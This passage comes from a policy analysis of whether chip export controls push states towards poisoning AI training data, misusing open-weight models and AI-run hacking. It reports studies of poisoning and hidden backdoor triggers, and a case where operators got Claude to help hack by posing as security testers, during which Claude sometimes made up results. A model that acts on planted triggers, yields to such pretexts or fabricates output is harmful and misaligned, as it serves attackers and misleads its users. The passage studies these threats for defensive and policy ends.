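Later studies have looked at some of these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get from the web into a training set. Most pages gave outsiders no way to add text, and the developers' filters removed most of what remained, so planted text would reach the training set from about 0.13% of pages. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues still consider feasible.

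They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. After later training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of this bias and the larger ones less than 15%. By contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a hidden trigger could survive later clean training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and did so more often in the larger ones. The results may differ because a mild preference is easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger. All of these models are far smaller than leading ones, so neither trend is a safe guide to what would happen there.

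*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) partly replicates the finding that poisoning takes a constant number of examples. In its test, 100 poisoned examples stayed about as effective when the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. This range is narrower than the one tested by Souly and colleagues, who increased the number of clean fine-tuning examples a hundredfold.

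### The Pravda network

The real case people cite most often is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. According to EUvsDisinfo, the French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that Viginum also named the company that manages it, TigerWeb, an IT firm in Russian-occupied Crimea. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* dates the launch to April 2022 and describes about 150 sites covering 49 countries.

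The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated that the network publishes at least 3 million articles a year. NewsGuard cites 3.6 million for 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The network copies articles instead of writing them, so even this volume needs little compute.

The American Sunlight Project inferred from the Pravda network's behaviour that the network was meant for AI models more than for people, and called this "LLM grooming". The best-known statement of intent comes from Dougan, CopyCop's suspected operator, who told a Moscow audience in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." His remark shows that the idea had reached Russian propagandists by then, but not why somebody else had started the Pravda network almost three years earlier.

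### How often chatbots repeat its claims

Alarm about the network began with a NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. According to Militarnyi, the chatbots gave no answer another 18% of the time.

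An audit that asks about known falsehoods can show that chatbots are vulnerable to them, but not how often ordinary users see them. Nor can it show that the network is responsible, because the same claims appear in the state media that the network copies. NewsGuard's earlier results add to the doubt about the network's role. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that in July 2024 chatbots repeated 32% of the claims from another Russian operation, which used fake local newspapers. If chatbots repeat Russian fabrications about a third of the time whether or not an operation floods the web with millions of articles, the flooding may add little.

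The chatbots also seem to have improved quickly. In NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (June 2025), they failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting non-answers as failures. Counted the same way, the March figure was about 52%, though the two sets of claims may not have been equally difficult.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the March audit. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published all its questions and had included in its count some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from two cities, four times each, and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8%, or 34 answers, cited a Pravda site. All 34 were answers to questions about narrow claims that reputable outlets hadn't covered, and none were among the 96 answers to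 broader questions. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite such sites when reliable sources are missing (a "data void") and found little evidence of grooming.

The study by Alyukov and colleagues is small, and they call it preliminary. It is good evidence that the network doesn't affect answers on most subjects, but weaker evidence against manipulation, because a propagandist can deliberately exploit a data void or create one by inventing an event that nobody else will report. The researchers expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of questions, but a propagandist might be content to influence answers to obscure ones.

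Three studies from late 2026 give a wider picture. The largest, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), generated its questions automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and news reports. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately asked about claims with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, tracked the sources AI search assistants cited during Latvia's parliamentary election.

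| Study | Questions and answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the network, put to ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even on propaganda themes |
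| GDI | Claims in data voids, 128 answers from each of two models | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Election questions, 18,263 answers | Hostile-state sources in 35% of Russian, 10% of English and 4% of Latvian answers |

The results conflict less than the percentages suggest, because the studies used different questions and counted different things. The wording of a question alone can double a rate. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine, and they cited Russian sources 11% of the time when the questions were neutral and 24% when they were manipulative, according to The Insider. A chatbot can also repeat a claim without endorsing it. In the GDI study, Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral's model in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

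One disagreement is harder to dismiss because hostile-state sources in the Latvian study appeared most often on well-documented topics, which data voids can't explain. But the covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. Both accounts may be right if chatbots cite Pravda sites when they find nothing better, and cite Russian state media because it produces so much of the news in Russian.

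### What has reached the training data

Those audits mostly reveal what chatbots retrieve. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for the network in training data by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) found that the archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

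A single release of the archive has roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages are at most 0.002% of what developers can draw on. DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment as a reason to worry anyway, since 40,000 is 160 times as many. The comparison is misleading because the experiment's documents all taught one simple response to one trigger. Pravda articles cover many subjects, and on most of them the archive has far more text from other sources.

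DFRLab also tested whether archived propaganda ends up in a model by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checking whether it could write the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't run the test for Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

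The audit therefore shows that the network's articles are available for training and that some archived propaganda gets into models, but not that any model has learned from Pravda. Even a model that can complete an article from memory might reject its claims when a user asks about them. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" therefore goes further than its evidence about models' answers.

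There is better evidence that state propaganda can change a model's answers, but it comes from China's ordinary media. A study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, summarised in CSMaP's *state media control influences large language models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in one open training set matched state-coordinated news. The researchers then trained a model further on such material. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that after 6,400 documents, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in about 80% of comparisons. The effect might be smaller if the same documents were scattered through a full training run.

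Chinese state-media text was on the web long before the chip controls, and Beijing didn't create those outlets to poison chatbots. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that, among state-media pages in English web crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Analysts therefore can't measure displacement by counting propaganda in today's training data unless they subtract this older trend.

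### Defences

Defences against retrieved propaganda are the easiest to deploy. *TRIS* (2026) describes a filter that checks retrieved documents before the model uses them. In a test with two to five planted documents per question, it cut the attack's success rate from 47–66% to 10% or less. Blocking known sites is simpler but may achieve less. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, they appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. About as many answers agreed with the false claims as before, although 34 is too few to detect a small difference. GDI had proposed the list as a possible solution, so it had no reason to play down the effect.

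Sadeghi describes the same problem in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, where some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but took the same stories from other propaganda outlets. NewsGuard sells rebuttals of false claims to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding that blocking sites isn't enough, but the GDI result also suggests that it isn't.

Training data is harder to clean. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the text removed planted nonsense but left about two thirds of planted false claims intact. Hidden triggers are even harder to find after training. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that earlier methods assumed knowledge that defenders usually lack. For example, someone who downloads an open-weight model can't inspect its training data. Even so, filtering training and retrieval data costs very little compared with a frontier training run, which matters in a cost-benefit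 analysis of this channel.

### Why the network began and grew

The Pravda network started in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine and one month after the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Western governments had tightened chip restrictions on Russia at about the same time, so the launch date alone is as consistent with displacement as with a response to the invasion or the ban. The date doesn't fit the explanation that the network was built to influence chatbots, since OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later.

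The network's content helps separate the candidates. About 40 of the 150 sites are in Russian and use the names of places in Ukraine, which suggests that the war was an early purpose. The rest mostly carry Russian state media and similar material to foreign readers, as one would expect after a media ban. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites, which may let material from sanctioned outlets back in. To the extent that the network circumvents the media ban, an analyst should attribute it to that ban rather than to the chip controls.

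The rise of chatbots explains the network's growth better than chip restrictions do. The English-language site dates from 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and the network was publishing millions of articles a year by 2024. In those years, anyone with a message to spread gained a reason to get it into AI models, whether or not they had lost access to chips.

A shortage of frontier compute could have strengthened Russia's motive to influence other countries' chatbots, since a country that can't build the chatbots the world uses has more reason to influence them. In November 2023, Vladimir Putin complained that Western models ignore Russian culture, but he went on to promise more investment in Russian AI, so he wasn't presenting propaganda as a replacement for it. Russia wasn't a leader in AI before 2022 either. It also counts against displacement that copying articles takes web developers and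 cheap hosting, which Russia had all along. The war and the media ban best explain why the network started, and the spread of chatbots explains why it grew, so the compute shortage is at most a secondary motive.

China is a useful comparison because it has more to lose from chip controls. DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a network of pro-China news sites that Google described in 2024, and found that Common Crawl had saved many of its pages without any article text because of how the sites were built. Operators who wanted to reach AI models would probably have noticed the missing text. One network can't represent all of China's efforts, and newer ones may differ, but Glassbridge provides no evidence that the chip controls pushed China into data poisoning.

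## Test the open-weight channel

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls it completely, and no company sees their requests, whereas a propagandist who poisons data hopes to change a model that somebody else runs. Two claims connect open-weight models to chip controls. The first is that a state short of chips runs downloaded models instead of training its own. The second is that Chinese labs short of chips publish their weights because they can't serve users worldwide from their own data centres, and third parties then misuse the models.

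### Running someone else's model

Early on, Chinese labs did roughly what the claim about downloading predicts. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many of them built on Meta's open-weight models after the chip controls and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A chip shortage and ChatGPT's release would explain the timing equally well, since any developer that suddenly found itself behind would have started from the best free model.

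It also didn't last. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases, which lists only Meta and Mistral, a French company, for 2023. The first Chinese entry is from May 2024, and nearly all the entries since the start of 2025 are Chinese. The Chinese labs kept training models but used less compute. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about a thirtieth of the figure for xAI's Grok 4. Russia fits the claim better, because its developers build on other countries' models. Either way, running a downloaded model mostly circumvents the restrictions rather than displacing risk into another channel.

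### What a downloaded model needs

Open-weight models vary widely in the hardware they require. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, a common level of compression, they take up 13.5 gigabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 of them, which in practice means three servers with eight chips each. A hobbyist can't afford that, but a state can, even if it has to smuggle the chips.

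Serving the public is much harder. Moonshot AI reports that K3 has 104 billion active parameters, the ones used for each token, so a token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. If a million people each used a million tokens a day for programming, they would keep about 7,300 H100s busy at the speed assumed earlier for OpenAI's fleet. That is nearly ten times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. A real service would need more, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

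A compute restriction can therefore limit mass services and the training of the next model, but it can't affect copies people already have. No other American rule covers those copies either. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of advanced closed models but not published weights.

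An engineer at Z.AI, the Chinese lab also known as Zhipu, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the compute to deploy them on a threatening scale and the United States, which has the compute, also has better models. That is a fair point about threats to China, which the engineer was discussing, but it is less reassuring about fraud or hacking, where one running copy may be enough. People who can't afford the chips can also pay a company to host the model. One host, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*.

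The hardware barrier also weakens over time. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that a capability requiring a huge data centre one year can often run on a laptop or a single chip a few years later.

### How far open models trail

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag in days. For each major open-weight release, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index.

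| Model | Publisher | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag grows until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

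Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap of half a year or more in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzes 17 tests, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The three-month figure therefore probably understates the lag, at least for work unlike the tests.

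Llama 3.1 trailed the frontier in July 2024 by about as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in November 2026. Open models were already close behind the frontier when the best of them came from Meta, which had plenty of chips.

### Why Chinese labs publish

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives several reasons, most of them commercial. Free models win users quickly. One study it cites found that Chinese open models' share of worldwide use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. Free models also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Alibaba's free Qwen models bring customers to its cloud business, which rents computers to developers who build on them. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said openly that the company benefits this way.

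Smaller labs have no large cloud business to promote, so they publish weights for other reasons. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.AI, told an interviewer that publishing had made the company famous and brought in paying customers. He also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because otherwise "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on the company's own servers. Customers who distrust a Chinese server can run published weights on their own servers. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has described open source as more of a cultural behaviour than a commercial one, and said it earns respect.

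Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was blunter in March 2024, before his company published its main models. He said that if he had the leading model, publishing it would probably be irrational, and "it's the laggards who might do that instead". This suggests that if chip controls keep Chinese labs behind, they also indirectly encourage those labs to publish their models. But every lab except the leader is behind with or without chip controls, and Meta also published Llama while it was behind.

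### Whether chip shortages are a reason

Moonshot offers the best evidence that a lack of serving capacity matters. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computers and it stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. About a week later it published the weights, which let companies with more chips host the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that this effectively gives Moonshot the use of other people's compute. He thinks limited compute makes publishing more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. Moonshot had published the weights of its previous main model, Kimi K2, a year earlier, so the rush of subscribers can't have persuaded it to publish.

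Cheung and Wang go further and call Beijing's support for open weights a deliberate response to constraints. They quote Liang telling investors that China has only 5% of America's compute. His remark establishes the shortage but doesn't show that it led anyone to publish weights. None of the Chinese founders and executives quoted by Cheung and Wang or by Kotasthane and colleagues gives a lack of serving capacity as the reason. This isn't conclusive, since a company looking for customers and investors has little reason to advertise that it can't meet demand.

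Kotasthane and colleagues call the serving explanation a myth. They argue first that China has spare capacity for running models. Their second argument is that if shortages drove publication, the labs with the fewest chips would publish the most, whereas Alibaba has the most compute in China and publishes the most. The first argument is hard to reconcile with Moonshot turning customers away, or with Liu and Osawa's report, in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, that compute is a growing constraint on Z.AI. The spare capacity may be in the wrong places or on chips that run these models badly. The second argument is better, though Alibaba has kept some of its most capable models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

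Labs short of chips have also kept models closed. In spring 2026, Alibaba and Z.AI both released new models without weights, which ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes to a need to make money. This is a problem for the serving explanation. When another company hosts a lab's free model, the host collects most of the fees, so a lab short of both chips and money has a reason to keep its weights private and charge more for the capacity it has.

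The timing supports the same conclusion. Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024, well after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023. According to Li, the company changed its mind because of the success of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. A chip shortage may also have strengthened the decision, since the United States blocked sales of the H20 chip in April 2025, three months before Z.AI and Moonshot published major models.

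### Military and security use

Chinese military researchers have used open models from both countries. In November 2024, Reuters reported that a group including researchers from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science had built a tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama 2 13B. They trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer military questions, and hoped to use it later for planning and training. Meta's terms prohibit military use, but Meta can't enforce them against someone who already has the weights.

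The researchers probably used Llama because it was free and good enough. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the choice. Training a model like Llama 2 13B from scratch takes about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a week on 750 H100s, and China had far more compute than that.

DeepSeek's models have since become popular with the Chinese military. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms company Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek, and that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. Product launches and tenders are evidence of interest in the models, but not of how much soldiers rely on them. There is even less evidence of police use, mainly the status reports in which a ChatGPT user described locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen.

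Cheung and Wang argue that an army that holds a model's weights can run it offline and train it on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. An army would want these advantages even if it could buy any Nvidia chip. China's military also doesn't need DeepSeek to publish its weights, because a Chinese lab could share them privately. Publication mostly adds users outside China, such as CopyCop, which uses an altered version of Llama.

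### What Moonshot removed

A lab that publishes its model's weights can still reduce the harm the model does. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the published model would be less useful to hackers. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models tried to exploit real software flaws.

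| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, perhaps because a model that gets much better at programming also gets better at finding and using flaws. A hacker could instead download DeepSeek's open model, which did better on the same test. One lab's restraint achieves little when a rival publishes something as capable, though it would matter more if the others followed. Moonshot did more than it had for K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards didn't block attempts by British and American government testers to develop exploits.

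### How much to charge to the controls

Capable open-weight models barely existed before October 2022, when the restrictions began, so the usual comparison with earlier years doesn't work for this channel. The best available baseline is what publishers outside China have released. Export controls haven't left Meta, Mistral or Amazon short of chips, yet all three have published weights, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. If every Chinese model disappeared, most people who misuse them would switch to one of these publishers' models.

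They would lose some capability. In December 2026, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. The gap was often wider before Amazon released Ergo. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored about 11 points higher than gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index, a gap of five or six months given that 8 points correspond to about four months. Chinese competition may also have encouraged American companies to publish, and if so, the gap would be even wider without it.

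The controls could also weaken the tools available for misuse, because if they slow Chinese labs down, those labs will publish weaker models than they otherwise would. The net effect depends on how likely it is that the labs publish only because of the controls.

This estimate assumes that the controls hold Chinese labs back by three months, which is about how far their best open model trails the frontier. Labs that learn partly by copying the leader would struggle to gain much more than that without the controls. If the labs would have published their models anyway, the controls delay the best downloadable model by three months. If they publish only because of the controls, that model becomes available earlier, by however long the next-best open model would have taken to match it. The table gives the average effect in months, with a minus sign for a delay.

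| Chance that labs publish only because of the controls | Next-best open model 3 months behind | Next-best open model 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| 25% | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | +1.5 |
| 75% | +1.5 | +3.75 |

Given the commercial reasons and the timing, a chance of 10% to 25% seems fair for a lab like Moonshot, and less for Alibaba, which earns money from the cloud customers its models attract. On those figures, the controls slightly weaken the open models available for misuse, and the displacement rate for this channel is a little below zero. The result is sensitive to the assumed delay. If the controls delay Chinese labs by only one month, a 25% chance cancels the benefit when the next-best model is three months behind, and outweighs it when that model is six months behind.

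A few months' difference in the capability of the best open-weight models also matters much more for some kinds of misuse than for others. CopyCop uses a small model from 2024, so the difference would hardly affect it. Hackers gain more from each improvement. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes GLM 5.3, a Z.AI model from August 2026, turning published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

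Two developments could soon improve the estimate. The first is the November 2026 rule that limits the chips Chinese labs can rent abroad. If chip shortages drive labs to publish their weights, they should now publish more readily. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that month without its weights, which is early evidence against this, but Willison reported that Z.AI said it would publish them after "safety hardening", so the delay may be short. The second is that Beijing is considering limits on foreign downloads of China's best models. If Chinese labs stop publishing while chips are still scarce, a lack of serving capacity can't have been forcing them to publish.

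## Test the cyber channel

Displacement into hacking is more plausible than displacement into the other channels. States hacked one another long before they had AI, hacking costs little, and Yoo and Lee found more recorded spying by states under export sanctions. But AI-run hacking also improves with extra compute, and a campaign against many targets can use a lot of it. A compute restriction may therefore push a state towards hacking while weakening the attacks it can carry out, and the displacement rate depends on which effect is larger.

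### What compute adds to an attack

The UK's AISI measures models' hacking skill by letting them attack practice networks, called cyber ranges. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range imitated a company's network and took 32 steps to complete. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8.

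Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, it would complete about six more steps, compared with the eight added by eighteen months of model improvements. Those improvements therefore helped somewhat more than running a model with ten times the compute.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 shorter hacking puzzles, with five attempts at each puzzle and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit. Newer models solved more puzzles and used fewer tokens on those they solved, so any given attack takes fewer tokens as models improve, while harder attacks become possible with large token budgets. By June 2026, a version of Anthropic's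 Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish both of AISI's ranges.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out to 5.4 points per doubling. An attacker with only a seventh of the larger budget would be 2.8 doublings short and would succeed about 15% of the time. The sevenfold cut in compute would therefore reduce the success rate by only about half.

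Real targets also defend themselves. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to its practice networks. An Opus 4.6 defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines on a simulated military network and cut the number of compromised machines on a simulated business network by 45%. Model quality affected the attackers' success more than any other factor. Defenders use compute too, so a restriction that applies only to the attacker's country helps defenders stay ahead.

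### The compute behind 200 targets

A campaign from October 2026 shows how much compute hackers use in practice. The security company CrowdStrike attributed it to Vapor Panda, an espionage group with links to China. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group used ARTEX, a framework that splits an attack among several AI agents, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers got into nine of them. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek's models, and in one intrusion they read about 1.4 billion tokens.

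If the model used about 100 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K3 does, reading 1.4 billion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^20 operations, or ten days on a single H100. The actual compute was probably lower, because agents reread the same text many times and servers can store the results of processing it. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average, and at that rate the intrusion would have cost about $280.

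If all 200 targets had taken as much compute, the campaign would have kept about 185 H100s busy for its 11 days. That is a quarter of the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. A state attacking 10,000 organisations at once on the same scale would need about 9,300 H100s. If China has a seventh of America's compute, it has the equivalent of at least 240,000 H100s, even if OpenAI's fleet is the only American compute counted. The larger campaign would use less than 4% of that.

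An intelligence service with priority access to the country's chips could therefore run very large campaigns under the current controls. It can also tolerate frequent failures. Storm-0940, another Chinese group that uses ARTEX, gained privileged access to some organisations in under three hours, although most of its attempts failed, as Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*.

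Longer operations could change this. The Decoder describes an AISI finding that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A state that ran thousands of week-long attacks year-round would need a noticeable number of chips, but no disclosed campaign comes close to that scale.

Chip controls weaken hacking more by delaying better models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, the 13-month delay estimated earlier for a sevenfold compute shortage would leave hackers with models that handle tasks about a seventh as long. With the six-to-seven-month lag that Barry measured for open-weight models, the tasks would be about two fifths as long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports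 that the newest American models have since beaten the trend, so a given delay may now leave hackers further behind. But many hackers don't have to use Chinese models, so the delay doesn't affect them.

### Hacking on American chips

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences. Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

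As with propagandists who use ChatGPT, chip controls didn't stop these operators, because the model ran on the servers Anthropic uses for its customers. The November 2026 rule doesn't stop them either, because an operator with a false account doesn't appear to be a Chinese company.

A month before Anthropic published its account, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described less ambitious cases. One cluster of accounts overlapped with a group that Proofpoint had seen targeting Taiwan's chip industry. Its operators used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and fix their code, and asked it about automating more of their work with DeepSeek. OpenAI also banned Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled that of North Korean hackers. It blocks access from North Korea and couldn't confirm who ran the accounts. OpenAI did not find that the model had given the hackers a new capability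 in either case.

By 2026 this had changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and in most of them AI carried out or coordinated the attack. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude at every stage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Russia is also under chip restrictions, but these did not stop the group from using one of the best American models.

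A state that hacks with Claude has bypassed Anthropic's access rules. The hacking is also displacement only if the state would not have hacked those targets without the chip controls, and ministries and defence companies were targets long before the controls began.

### What customer checks can stop

AI companies can counter false accounts by checking who their customers are and what they do. Anthropic took ten days to map the September 2025 campaign, closing accounts as it found them. In the year to March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. That count excludes any accounts it missed. The company's September 2026 report gives no overall figures for misuse, as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*.

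False accounts can generate far more traffic than hackers need. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over about three months to Alibaba, from more than 3,500 accounts that it called fraudulent. The accounts were used for distillation rather than hacking, but a company that takes weeks to find that much traffic will struggle to spot a few dozen hackers by volume alone.

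Stolen accounts are an even harder problem. Software reaches a paid AI service through an API key, a code that works like a password, and hackers steal these keys from companies that leave them exposed. A stolen key gives them free compute, and their activity appears under the real customer's name. One French-speaking activist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Even a perfect identity check would have approved the companies that owned the keys, so a provider also has to watch for suspicious behaviour.

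Stronger safeguards may be working for the most capable models. Anthropic found no hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, and one criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model failed each time. But the company can report only the misuse it detects, and it has a commercial interest in its best models looking safe.

Hackers who lose access can switch to a model that no American company controls. Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek, and Zorz describes a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Deepwatch, another security company, describes a suspected Chinese state campaign that used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and carried out the work with Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model run commands. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so customer checks can't stop a hacker from running a private copy.

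Chip controls and customer checks therefore depend on each other. Chip controls have delayed Chinese models, but that makes little difference to hackers who can easily rent Claude. The delay starts to matter when customer checks work, because hackers then have to use the Chinese models instead. The benefit is limited to the gap between the best model hackers can rent or steal access to and the best one they can download.

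### Whether hacking had room to grow

China had large, skilled hacking groups well before October 2022. According to Anthropic, they were limited mainly by the supply of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and of people who could use them. Money alone doesn't remove that limit quickly, as North Korea's long build-up showed.

AI has begun to remove it. Anthropic found one Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about 50 organisations and kept AI agents searching for new flaws around the clock. Two of its members were undergraduates, and the case shows how much a small team can now attempt. Anthropic didn't name a state sponsor. The group scouted foreign governments, but its hands-on break-ins were all of victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign espionage operation.

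The displacement claim therefore does better on the room check here than it did for influence operations, which were limited by a shortage of audience. A state that wants more hacking can now get it by adding compute and a few operators. AI engineers also have skills useful for hacking, so a government could in principle move them from a struggling lab to a hacking unit, though nothing known about Moonshot or Z.AI suggests this has happened. And AI removed the shortage of hackers for every government, including those that never lost access to chips.

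### What the record since 2022 shows

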